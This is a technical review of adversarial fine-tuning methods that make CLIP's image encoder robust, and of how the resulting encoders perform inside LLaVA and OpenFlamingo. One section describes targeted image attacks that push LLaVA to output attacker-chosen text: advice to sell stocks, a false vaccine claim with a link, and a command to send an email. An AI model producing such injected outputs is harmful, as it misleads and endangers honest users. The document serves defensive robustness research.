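Many vision-language models reuse CLIP's image encoder, so a robust version of it could protect all of them. Repeating CLIP's whole training with adversarial images would take several times as much computation as the original training. Researchers began instead with adversarial fine-tuning, which briefly trains the existing encoder on adversarial examples.

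CLIP is valuable because it can handle classes it wasn't trained to recognise, but fine-tuning uses one dataset with one list of classes. Robustness on that list is of little use if it doesn't carry over to other classes, or if the encoder gets much worse at everything else. Later work builds on two methods. TeCoA (2022) trains the encoder to match an attacked image to the correct class description, and FARE (2024) trains it to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one.

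### TeCoA: matching attacked images to descriptions

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Their goal was zero-shot adversarial robustness, meaning robust accuracy on datasets not used in fine-tuning.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give each attacked image the right class number. These numbers are arbitrary, so class 12 is no more like class 13 than it is like class 900. *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* (Mao and Yang, 2023) explains that this kind of training makes the model robust only on the task used in training. TeCoA instead uses CLIP's class descriptions as targets. Similar things have descriptions with similar embeddings, so training that moves an attacked image's embedding back towards "a photo of a golden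 retriever" probably also moves it towards "a photo of a dog", even if "dog" isn't a training class. Mao and Yang attribute the transfer of robustness to new tasks to this structure in language.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The text encoder, whose weights stay frozen, supplies the embedding of a description for every class in the training data.
2. PGD alters each training image within the radius to make the right description less probable.
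3. The training algorithm changes the image encoder's weights to make the right description more probable for the altered image.

Write φ for the image encoder, z for the attacked image, t₁ to t_K for the embeddings of the K descriptions and y for the right class. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,z,y) = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_y)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_k)}}.$$

Apart from the multiplier s, which this formula leaves out, it is the image-to-text half of CLIP's own training loss, with class descriptions in place of the captions in a batch. Over n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the fine-tuning solves

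$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,z,y_i),$$

which is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues applied to CLIP as a classifier.

Consider the invented dog picture from the introduction to CLIP, this time with the multiplier of 100 included. An attack lowers the picture's similarity with "dog" to 0.25 and raises its similarity with "cat" to 0.26, so the probability of "dog" is 27% and the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. If fine-tuning restores the similarities to 0.27 and 0.24 on the attacked picture, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss depends only on these similarities, not on where the embedding was before.

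Mao and colleagues compared two ways of adapting CLIP with adversarial training. Fine-tuning changes the image encoder's weights, while visual prompt tuning keeps them fixed and learns a small set of extra values that are fed to the encoder with every image. Visual prompts worked better when the training used no text, and fine-tuning worked better when it did. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning can change the encoder a lot, which is risky if nothing in the loss keeps images aligned with their descriptions. Visual prompts can do less damage, but they also leave less room for improvement when the loss provides a good target.

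The best combination was fine-tuning with text, which raised robust accuracy over the original CLIP by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The training images came from ImageNet, but one dataset in 16 can't account for a gain of this size.

The published TeCoA model was trained against attacks that were weak by later standards. Schlarmann and colleagues explain that it is a ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder than the one in LLaVA, trained with two-step attacks at 1/255 for ten epochs (passes through the training data). On 13 datasets other than ImageNet, they measured an average robust accuracy of 38.2% at 1/255, compared with 0.3% for the original encoder. At 4/255, the model's robust accuracy was only 9.8%. Its clean accuracy was 50.3%, down from 64.1% for the original encoder.

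### What TeCoA's loss leaves free

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to TeCoA's fixed list of descriptions. ImageNet has one general class for airliners. TeCoA trains the encoder to place every attacked airliner near that class's description, but its loss doesn't penalise the encoder for losing the differences between a Boeing and an Airbus. Descriptions outside the list don't influence the training, so the encoder can become badly distorted for the classes they describe.

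Fine-tuning on a small dataset causes some of this damage, whether or not the images are adversarial. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on clean images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, which raised accuracy on TinyImageNet but lowered it on the other datasets. Fine-tuning on TeCoA's adversarial images moved the weights further from their original values than clean images did. Wang and colleagues treat both effects as overfitting, which their method counters by comparing the new encoder's outputs with the original's.

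TeCoA's use of cosine similarity causes a different problem for models like LLaVA. Cosine similarity depends on the direction of an embedding but not its length. Suppose the original encoder gives a picture the embedding (3, 4), and two descriptions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. If fine-tuning changes the picture's embedding to (30, 40), the similarities stay the same, and so do TeCoA's loss and CLIP's zero-shot answer.

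The change would affect a language model that receives the embedding. Suppose a projection matrix, like the one in LLaVA, has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). It turns the original embedding into (10, −1) and the new one into (100, −10). The projection and the language model were trained on vectors of the original size, so these larger values are unlike anything in that training. The fine-tuned encoder might also make one picture's embedding ten times longer and another's half as long, in which case no single correction factor would restore both.

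The example is simplified, because LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, not the summary vector. TeCoA's loss doesn't stop those patch vectors from changing either, so the same concern applies. Builders could retrain the part that connects the encoder to the language model, but they would have to do this for every system that uses the encoder, and it would not restore distinctions that the encoder no longer makes.

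### FARE: keeping the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues wanted an encoder that could replace CLIP's in a finished system without any retraining. Their method, Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), uses neither labels nor the text encoder. A frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, embeds the clean image x. The encoder in training, φ, then has to produce nearly the same vector for every image z within the radius:

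$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

PGD searches for the image z with the greatest distance, and the training algorithm then changes φ to reduce that distance. The search is almost the same as an untargeted attack on the embedding. PGD's usual random starting point matters because the two encoders are identical at the start of training, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, and an attack starting there would have no gradient to follow.

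In the rescaling example, FARE's loss on the clean image alone would be the squared distance between (30, 40) and (3, 4), or 2,025, whereas TeCoA's loss didn't change. Because the clean image is one of the images within the radius, a small FARE loss means both that the new encoder's output is close to the old one's on clean images and that an attack can't move the new encoder's output far.

TeCoA needs a class label for each training image, while FARE can train on any collection of images without labels. FARE trains the new encoder to match the original encoder's output on clean images. If the original CLIP misclassifies a clean image, FARE therefore trains the new encoder to make the same mistake, even when the image is adversarially perturbed.

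Zero-shot classification relies on cosine similarity, so Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that keeping the embedding in place keeps the similarities in place. For any image x and any text embedding t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),t)-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),t)\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\lVert\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2},\frac{2}{\lVert\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\rVert_2}\right)\lVert\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2,$$

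where φ_FT is the fine-tuned encoder.

To prove the theorem, let a be the original embedding and b the new one. A cosine depends only on directions, so the two cosines differ by at most the distance between the unit vectors a/‖a‖ and b/‖b‖. That distance is at most the sum of two steps, from b/‖b‖ to a/‖b‖ and from a/‖b‖ to a/‖a‖. The first step has length ‖a − b‖/‖b‖. The second only rescales a and has length |‖a‖ − ‖b‖|/‖b‖, which is also at most ‖a − b‖/‖b‖ because the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them. The total is therefore at most 2‖a − b‖/‖b‖. Swapping a and b gives the same bound with ‖a‖ in the denominator, and the theorem takes the smaller of the two.

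If an original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.05 of it, no cosine similarity can change by more than 0.01. A picture with similarities of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat" keeps at least 0.26 for "dog" and at most 0.25 for "cat", so the answer is still "dog". The bound holds for every description, including ones not considered during training. The proof also works if b is the embedding of an attacked image, because it doesn't assume that both vectors come from the same picture.

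The theorem justifies the choice of loss but doesn't certify that a model is robust. PGD finds a large distance, but not necessarily the largest, and training doesn't bring the distances close to zero. Schlarmann and colleagues measured these distances on 500 ImageNet images.

| Encoder | Mean squared distance, clean images | Mean squared distance, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
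| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

A squared distance of 81.9 is a distance of about 9. For an embedding of length 10, the theorem would then allow a cosine to change by as much as 1.8. Since a cosine can change by at most 2, this bound is very weak. The measured distances are more useful for comparing the encoders. An attack moves the original encoder's output a long way. TeCoA's output is already far from the original on clean pictures, and the attack adds little to that distance. FARE's output stays much closer in both cases, as it should for an encoder meant to replace the original.

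FARE's loss covers only the summary vector, although LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the patch vectors. Including all the vectors took more memory and computation and didn't improve the results. Neither the loss nor the theorem ensures that the patch vectors keep their original values, so the claim that FARE's encoder can replace the original one in an existing chat model rests on experiments. The choice of distance measure seems to matter less. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences on a ViT-B/32 left average clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets unchanged at 48.6%, and robust accuracy at 4/255 unchanged at 21.9%.

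### What the training costs

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, the encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, with both methods. They trained each on ImageNet so that FARE had no data advantage, and made one version with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and another with 4/255. PGD took ten steps of 1/255 for each image.

Two epochs of fine-tuning were enough, with a reported computation of about 0.2% of that used for CLIP's original training. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Two epochs over ImageNet's 1.28 million images come to 2.56 million images, and each needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, or about 28 million in all. That is 0.22% of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training, which took 32 epochs over 400 million pairs. Without the attack it would be 0.02%, so nearly all the computation in fine-tuning goes into making adversarial images.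 LLaVA and OpenFlamingo need no further training, because the new encoder replaces the old one directly.

A low learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) helped preserve clean accuracy. In trials on the smaller ViT-B/32, a rate ten times higher raised FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. The researchers chose the lower rate.

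They chose these settings on FARE, which might have put TeCoA at a disadvantage. To check, they retrained TeCoA on a ViT-B/32 at 1/255 and compared it with the model that Mao and colleagues had published. The retrained model had a clean accuracy of 70.3% on ImageNet, compared with 54.6% for the published one. On the zero-shot datasets, its clean accuracy was 53.1% compared with 50.3%, and both models had a robust accuracy of 38.2% at 1/255. The new settings suited TeCoA at least as well as the old ones, so the comparisons between FARE and TeCoA on ViT-L/14 are reasonably fair.

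### Zero-shot classification

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the main test on ImageNet, the training dataset, and on 13 zero-shot datasets, which neither method had trained on. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with AutoAttack's two gradient attacks, the second in a targeted form, for 100 steps each. Two columns show accuracy on ImageNet, and the other three show averages over the 13 zero-shot datasets.

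| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

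Both methods turn an encoder with no robustness into one that correctly classifies about a third of strongly attacked images on datasets it wasn't fine-tuned for. TeCoA does clearly better on ImageNet, where it used labels during fine-tuning. At 2/255, its clean accuracy on ImageNet rose above the original CLIP's because the fine-tuning also trained the encoder to classify ImageNet's classes.

On the zero-shot datasets, FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images, where it leads by about seven points at either training radius. Its half-point lead under attack at 4/255 depends on one of the 13 datasets, PCAM. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%. PCAM contains pathology images in two classes, so guessing gives about 50%. FARE scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% at both attack radii, which is what an encoder would score by giving nearly every image the same answer.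 TeCoA fell to 44.0% at 4/255. FARE's lead at 2/255 depends less on PCAM and is just under four points without it.

FARE also depends more than TeCoA on training at a large enough radius. Among encoders trained at 2/255, TeCoA was 6.5 points more robust than FARE at 4/255. The smaller ViT-B/32 encoders, trained at 1/255, showed the same pattern. At 1/255, robust accuracy was 38.0% for FARE and 38.2% for the retrained TeCoA, but at 4/255 it fell to 2.9% for FARE and 9.6% for TeCoA. A FARE encoder trained at a small radius keeps most of CLIP's clean accuracy but offers little protection against larger perturbations.

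The averages also hide very large differences between datasets. The encoders below trained at 4/255.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (common animals and vehicles) | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.7% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
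| Flowers (flower species) | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 31.8% | 11.8% | 22.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images of land) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 11.1% |

On EuroSAT, FARE lost more than two-thirds of CLIP's accuracy on clean images. It was also less accurate than TeCoA on them, which is unusual. Under attack, it was hardly better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time because EuroSAT has ten classes. FARE trained at 2/255 still had a clean accuracy of only 25.4%. On aircraft, FARE kept about two-thirds of CLIP's modest clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell almost to zero under an attack at 4/255.

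Fine distinctions between classes are part of the explanation, since the descriptions of two aircraft models are probably close together and a small shift is enough to confuse them. But both methods did well on pet breeds, which also differ only slightly. Both methods probably protect CLIP mostly on images that resemble the ones used for fine-tuning, since ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds and hardly any satellite images. FARE doesn't need labels, so it could train on a broader collection of images, but these experiments used only ImageNet.

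### The new encoders inside chat models

Schlarmann and colleagues next put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, leaving the rest of both systems unchanged. They tested the systems on two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two sets of questions about images, VQAv2 and TextVQA. The averages below mix caption scores (CIDEr) with percentages of correct answers, so they are useful only for comparing encoders in the same system.

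| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

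On clean images, FARE's advantage over TeCoA is larger inside LLaVA, at nearly ten points, than in zero-shot classification. This fits the argument about rescaling, although these averages can't separate that effect from the loss of distinctions between classes. The researchers also tested a LLaVA with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, but only on clean images, because attacking it would have taken too much computation. The larger language model didn't compensate for a damaged encoder. It averaged 77.8 with the original CLIP, 65.4 with FARE trained at 4/255 and 55.7 with TeCoA.

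The loss of accuracy on clean images varies by task. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2's general questions fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in the picture, it fell by about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%, perhaps because a robust encoder has to ignore small details that reading requires. In a hallucination test that asked whether a named object was in the picture, LLaVA's F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented objects, was 84.5 with the original CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. On science questions with pictures, which depend more on the language model, the three encoders were closer, at 64.5%, 62.3% and 59.9% respectively.

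An attacker with the encoder's weights can still greatly reduce the robust systems' performance. LLaVA with FARE scored 102.4 for its captions of clean COCO images but 40.9 for images attacked at 4/255, and its accuracy on VQAv2 dropped from 68.3% to 30.5%. TeCoA did slightly better on attacked VQAv2 images, at 31.7%.

These robust scores would have been much higher under a weaker attack. Under the single attack that Schlarmann and Hein had used in 2023, OpenFlamingo with the FARE encoder kept a caption score of 55.6 at 4/255. The new tests used a sequence of attacks. Each COCO image has five correct captions, and the sequence first tried to make each of them unlikely in turn, at low numerical precision to save time. It dropped an image as soon as its score had collapsed, then ran a slower, higher-precision attack on the remaining images, starting from the most damaging change found so far.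 On the same 200 images, the sequence lowered the score to 21.7. It took 40 minutes on average, compared with just over five hours for the single attack, because the slower attack ran only on the images that needed it. For the original CLIP, the score was 2.9 under the single attack and 1.1 under the sequence, so an attack that is strong enough to break an undefended model can still overstate the robustness of a defended one.

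### Chosen sentences and borrowed images

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on LLaVA, using six target texts that could harm an honest user. These included advice to sell stocks, a false vaccine claim with a link, and a command that would make an assistant send an email. They tested each text on 25 images, ran each attack for 10,000 steps, and counted it as a success only if the output contained the exact text.

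With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 images at both 2/255 and 4/255. With TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255, it failed on every image at both radii. With the encoders trained at 2/255, it also failed on every image at 2/255, but at 4/255 it succeeded on 3.3% of the images for TeCoA and 2.0% for FARE. With only 150 images, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Even so, the drop from success on every image to success on none is the clearest benefit of the new encoders in these experiments.

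A model that resists the attacker's target text can still describe the picture incorrectly. When an attack tried to make LLaVA advise selling stocks, the version with TeCoA described a yellow train as a yellow bus parked at a gas station, while the version with FARE still described a train on the tracks. For a picture of two horses in the snow, TeCoA's caption mentioned a black dog and FARE's a single horse. Given one clean picture, LLaVA with the original encoder described people in a boat on a river, but with FARE it described people pulling a sled. Mistakes like these help to explain how targeted attacks on a system can have a 0% success rate while untargeted ones still cut its caption score by more than half.

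The last test assumed an attacker who doesn't have the new encoder. With the original CLIP, adversarial COCO images made against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 had also fooled LLaVA, and those made against LLaVA had fooled OpenFlamingo. Schlarmann and colleagues showed the same images to both systems with the new encoders. With FARE trained at 4/255, the caption scores were 108.8 for LLaVA and 75.7 for OpenFlamingo, and with TeCoA they were 93.5 and 65.0. These are about the same as each system's scores on clean images, so the attack had almost no effect.

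FARE trained at 2/255 did best in this transfer test, scoring 115.9 with LLaVA and 78.0 with OpenFlamingo. A little robustness is enough against images made on the original CLIP, so the encoder that loses less clean accuracy scores higher. That would be a good reason to prefer the smaller training radius if attackers had access only to the original encoder. But the robust encoders are public, so an attacker can also compute adversarial images on them, and the test didn't include any such images.

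## Can fine-tuning keep more of the original model's accuracy?

TeCoA and FARE make CLIP more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures, especially pictures unlike those in ImageNet. Later methods try to reduce this loss of accuracy by using the original model as a guide, changing the training text or images, or keeping some of the original weights.

### Why training on ImageNet does damage elsewhere

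Some of the lost accuracy comes from fine-tuning itself, even on clean pictures. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on 100,000 clean ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, but its average over 14 other datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%, with losses of almost six points on types of food and on car models. When they instead used 100,000 clean pictures from the web with their original captions, the average was 62.1%.

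Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more. On the same 14 datasets, TeCoA averaged 51.4%, nearly 11 points below the original CLIP. The TeCoA run used more images and a higher learning rate, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but the narrow dataset probably explains only a small part of TeCoA's drop.

TeCoA's class descriptions can make this worse, because its loss matches every picture of a dog to the same sentence, whether the dog is on a beach or in a kitchen.

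### Guidance from the original model

PMG-AFT, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. Write x for the clean image, z for the attacked one, p_θ for the class probabilities from the encoder in training and p_org for those from a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{org}}(z)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

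The second term keeps the new encoder's output close to the original encoder's. The third keeps the new encoder's output on the attacked image close to its output on the clean one, much as TRADES does for classifiers. Both α and β are 1.

Suppose the new encoder gives "dog" a probability of 60% on an attacked picture, the original encoder gives it 80% on the same picture, and the new encoder gives it 90% on the clean version. The remaining probability goes to "cat" each time. The three terms are then 0.51, 0.10 and 0.31.

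Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and added the terms one at a time. The accuracies below are averages over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet, and the attack is ten-step PGD.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With guidance from the original | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both added terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The original CLIP averages 59.98% clean accuracy, and the guidance term restored most of what fine-tuning had lost. Adding the last term then lowered clean accuracy somewhat but increased robustness.

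The PGD figures overstate robustness. The undefended CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under the ten-step PGD attack but only 1.74% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT was still more accurate than TeCoA under AutoAttack (17.91% against 10.33%), but its accuracy was far lower than under PGD.

One weakness of this design is that it feeds the attacked picture to the original model. At the start of training the two encoders are identical, so an attack that fools one also fools the other, and the guidance term rewards the wrong answer. FARE avoids this by taking its target from the clean picture. PMG-AFT also takes about 50% longer per epoch than TeCoA.

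Yu, Zhang and Xu's 2024 method, text-guided attention (TGA-ZSR), uses the embedding of the correct class description to map which parts of the picture matter. It then trains the encoder to keep that map close to the original CLIP's when the picture is attacked.

### Captions in place of class names

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, addressed the problem of the single sentence per class. They used a vision-language model to describe each ImageNet picture in about 50 words, roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder can read. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a caption term to FARE's loss. For a batch of N attacked images zᵢ with captions whose embeddings are tᵢ, it is

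$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\lVert\phi(z_i)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\rVert_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\phi(z_i),t_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\cos(\phi(z_i),t_j)}}\right],$$

where s is CLIP's multiplier and λ is 10. The first term is FARE's distance from the original embedding. The second rewards the encoder for matching each attacked picture to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the batch.

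The attack used in training maximises the same loss, so it targets everything the caption mentions. Waseda and colleagues tested 10,000 pictures and found that clean pictures had an average similarity of 0.313 with their captions. TeCoA's attack lowered it to 0.203, FARE's to 0.157 and QT-AFT's to 0.091. Training against QT-AFT's attack should therefore protect more of what the picture shows.

They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a perturbation radius of 4/255, then tested it on 16 other datasets using AutoAttack's two gradient attacks at the same radius. They also trained versions with class names or altered captions.

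| Training text | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Class names, added to FARE's loss | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| Full captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Captions, nouns only | 51.1% | 25.6% |
| Captions without adjectives or adverbs | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| Captions with the words shuffled | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Captions helped more than class names, which supports the main idea. The evidence that adjectives and adverbs matter is less clear. Waseda and colleagues conclude that they do, because removing them lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points, but the nouns-only captions also lack them and did almost as well as full captions. Differences of a point or so between these versions may therefore mean little.

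The gain in clean accuracy is just as uncertain. QT-AFT led FARE by 1.3 points in the main test, which used up to 1,000 images per dataset, but trailed by 0.4 points on the full test sets. Its lead in robustness ranged from about half a point to 4.6 points, depending on the attack.

On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT kept more clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% against 54.5%) but was slightly less robust (24.7% against 25.5%). FARE was more robust on average only because of PCAM, a dataset of pathology images, where it scored 48.0% under attack, about the same as guessing, and QT-AFT scored 28.4%. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% under attack and FARE 23.5%. Inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the two encoders performed about equally well.

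Generating the captions took more computation than the fine-tuning. It took ten days on two processors, while fine-tuning the ViT-B/16 took about ten hours on one. A smaller captioning model generated captions in three days on one processor, and the fine-tuned model's robust accuracy was nearly the same (25.5%).

### Training on web images with CLIP's own loss

Xing and colleagues changed the images as well as the text. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original training, but with adversarial images. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so they sampled a million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection gathered from the web. They used CLIP's original contrastive loss, but kept the text encoder frozen and attacked every image.

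The attack works on a batch of 256 images at once. Each image is a wrong answer for the other 255 captions, so changing one image can raise the loss for the rest. TeCoA's attack treats each image separately.

Web captions are often inaccurate, and matching attacked images to them can distort the embeddings. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties. One compares matching probabilities, like the added terms in PMG-AFT, but with the batch's captions in place of class descriptions. The other compares embeddings. If the rows of X are the embeddings of a batch, each scaled to length 1, the second penalty is

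$$L_{\text{feat}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\lVert X_\theta^{\text{adv}}-X_{\text{org}}^{\text{adv}}\rVert_F+\lVert X_\theta^{\text{adv}}-X_\theta^{\text{clean}}\rVert_F\Big),$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It keeps the new encoder's embeddings of attacked images close both to the original encoder's and to its own embeddings of the clean images.

Xing and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with each method at 1/255, using ImageNet for every method except AdvFLYP. The table gives averages over 14 datasets, with AutoAttack as the attack.

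| Encoder | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 0.14% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 2.26% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27% | 34.94% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% | 3.98% |

The full AdvFLYP was the most robust at the training radius and kept more clean accuracy than any other method except FARE. Its clean accuracy was still six points below the original CLIP's, and it gave almost no protection at 4/255. The penalty on probabilities raised robust accuracy from 34.94% to 37.40% when used alone, and the penalty on embeddings raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%.

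Most of AdvFLYP's improvement over PMG-AFT can be achieved without web images. Xing and colleagues also trained on ImageNet pictures with generated captions, using the contrastive loss and both penalties. Robust accuracy was 36.93%, about three points above PMG-AFT and less than one point below AdvFLYP. The embedding penalty can't explain the improvement either, because adding it to PMG-AFT changed nothing. Waseda and colleagues had already found a gain of 2.5 points from replacing class names with captions, so two groups now have similar evidence that richer text helps.

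With only ImageNet class names as text, the contrastive loss gave 31.23% robust accuracy, a point less than TeCoA. A random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes contains about 33 pairs from the same class. In each pair, the loss treats one image's description as wrong for the other, even though it fits both.

Training on web images didn't help with every kind of picture. On EuroSAT's satellite images, the full AdvFLYP had a clean accuracy of 24.4%, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA and 38.3% for the original CLIP. A random sample of a million web images probably contains few satellite photographs. Xing and colleagues found that accuracy on clean and attacked images was still rising as the sample neared a million pairs, so a larger sample might improve it further.

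### Combining an original and a robust encoder

Another option is to merge two finished encoders. Fine-tuning starts from CLIP's own weights, so each weight in the robust encoder has a counterpart in the original. If θ₀ and θ_r are the two sets of weights, linear interpolation uses

$$\theta_a=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_r,\qquad 0\le a\le1.$$

Interpolation blends the original encoder (a = 0) with the robust one (a = 1). It needs no further training, and the user can choose the value of a afterwards. But the procedure doesn't check whether the blend is robust. Wang and colleagues found that PMG-AFT did better than interpolation on both clean and attacked images.

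To see which parts of the robust encoder matter, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, replaced the original CLIP's layers with FARE's, one after another from the input onwards. They tested each hybrid at 4/255 on Caltech256, a collection of common objects. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of pixels into vectors, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little. On flower species, replacing the later layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

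They also compared the encoders without attacking them, using centred kernel alignment. This method measures how similar each pair of images is at one layer and checks whether another layer gives the same pattern. The first block of the robust encoders didn't resemble any layer of the original. The original's first block was most like the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders, which therefore seem to detect edges and textures in later blocks than the original does.

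FARE's embedding layer also responds more strongly than the original CLIP's to gradual changes across the picture, and less strongly to fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies. FARE's first attention module gives nearly the same output for any picture. The average cosine similarity between its outputs for a random picture and a plain white image was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

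Nie and colleagues concluded that a defence should change only the start of the network. Their method, R-Adapt, keeps all of CLIP's weights and makes two additions. The first is a filter that slightly blurs the picture. The second replaces the output h of the first attention module with

$$\hat h=\alpha A+\beta h,$$

where A is a fixed array called the anchor. A can be the module's output for a white image, taken from either the original CLIP or a robust encoder, or the researchers can train it on 2,000 adversarial images. With an anchor from FARE, they set α to 1.2 and β to 0, so the module's output no longer depends on the picture at all. The picture still reaches later layers through a connection that bypasses the module.

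With a trained anchor, R-Adapt averaged 67.0% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 69.8% for CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. Its reported robust accuracy at 4/255 was 57.2%, compared with 52.8% for FARE. If these results hold, R-Adapt nearly removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, with very little training.

The figures for the older methods give a reason to doubt this. The table compares clean accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 4/255. The studies use different datasets, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact values.

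| Study | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 43.3% | 21.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Waseda and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 46.2% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 25.5% |
| Nie and colleagues | 49.6% | 48.2% | 56.2% | 52.8% |

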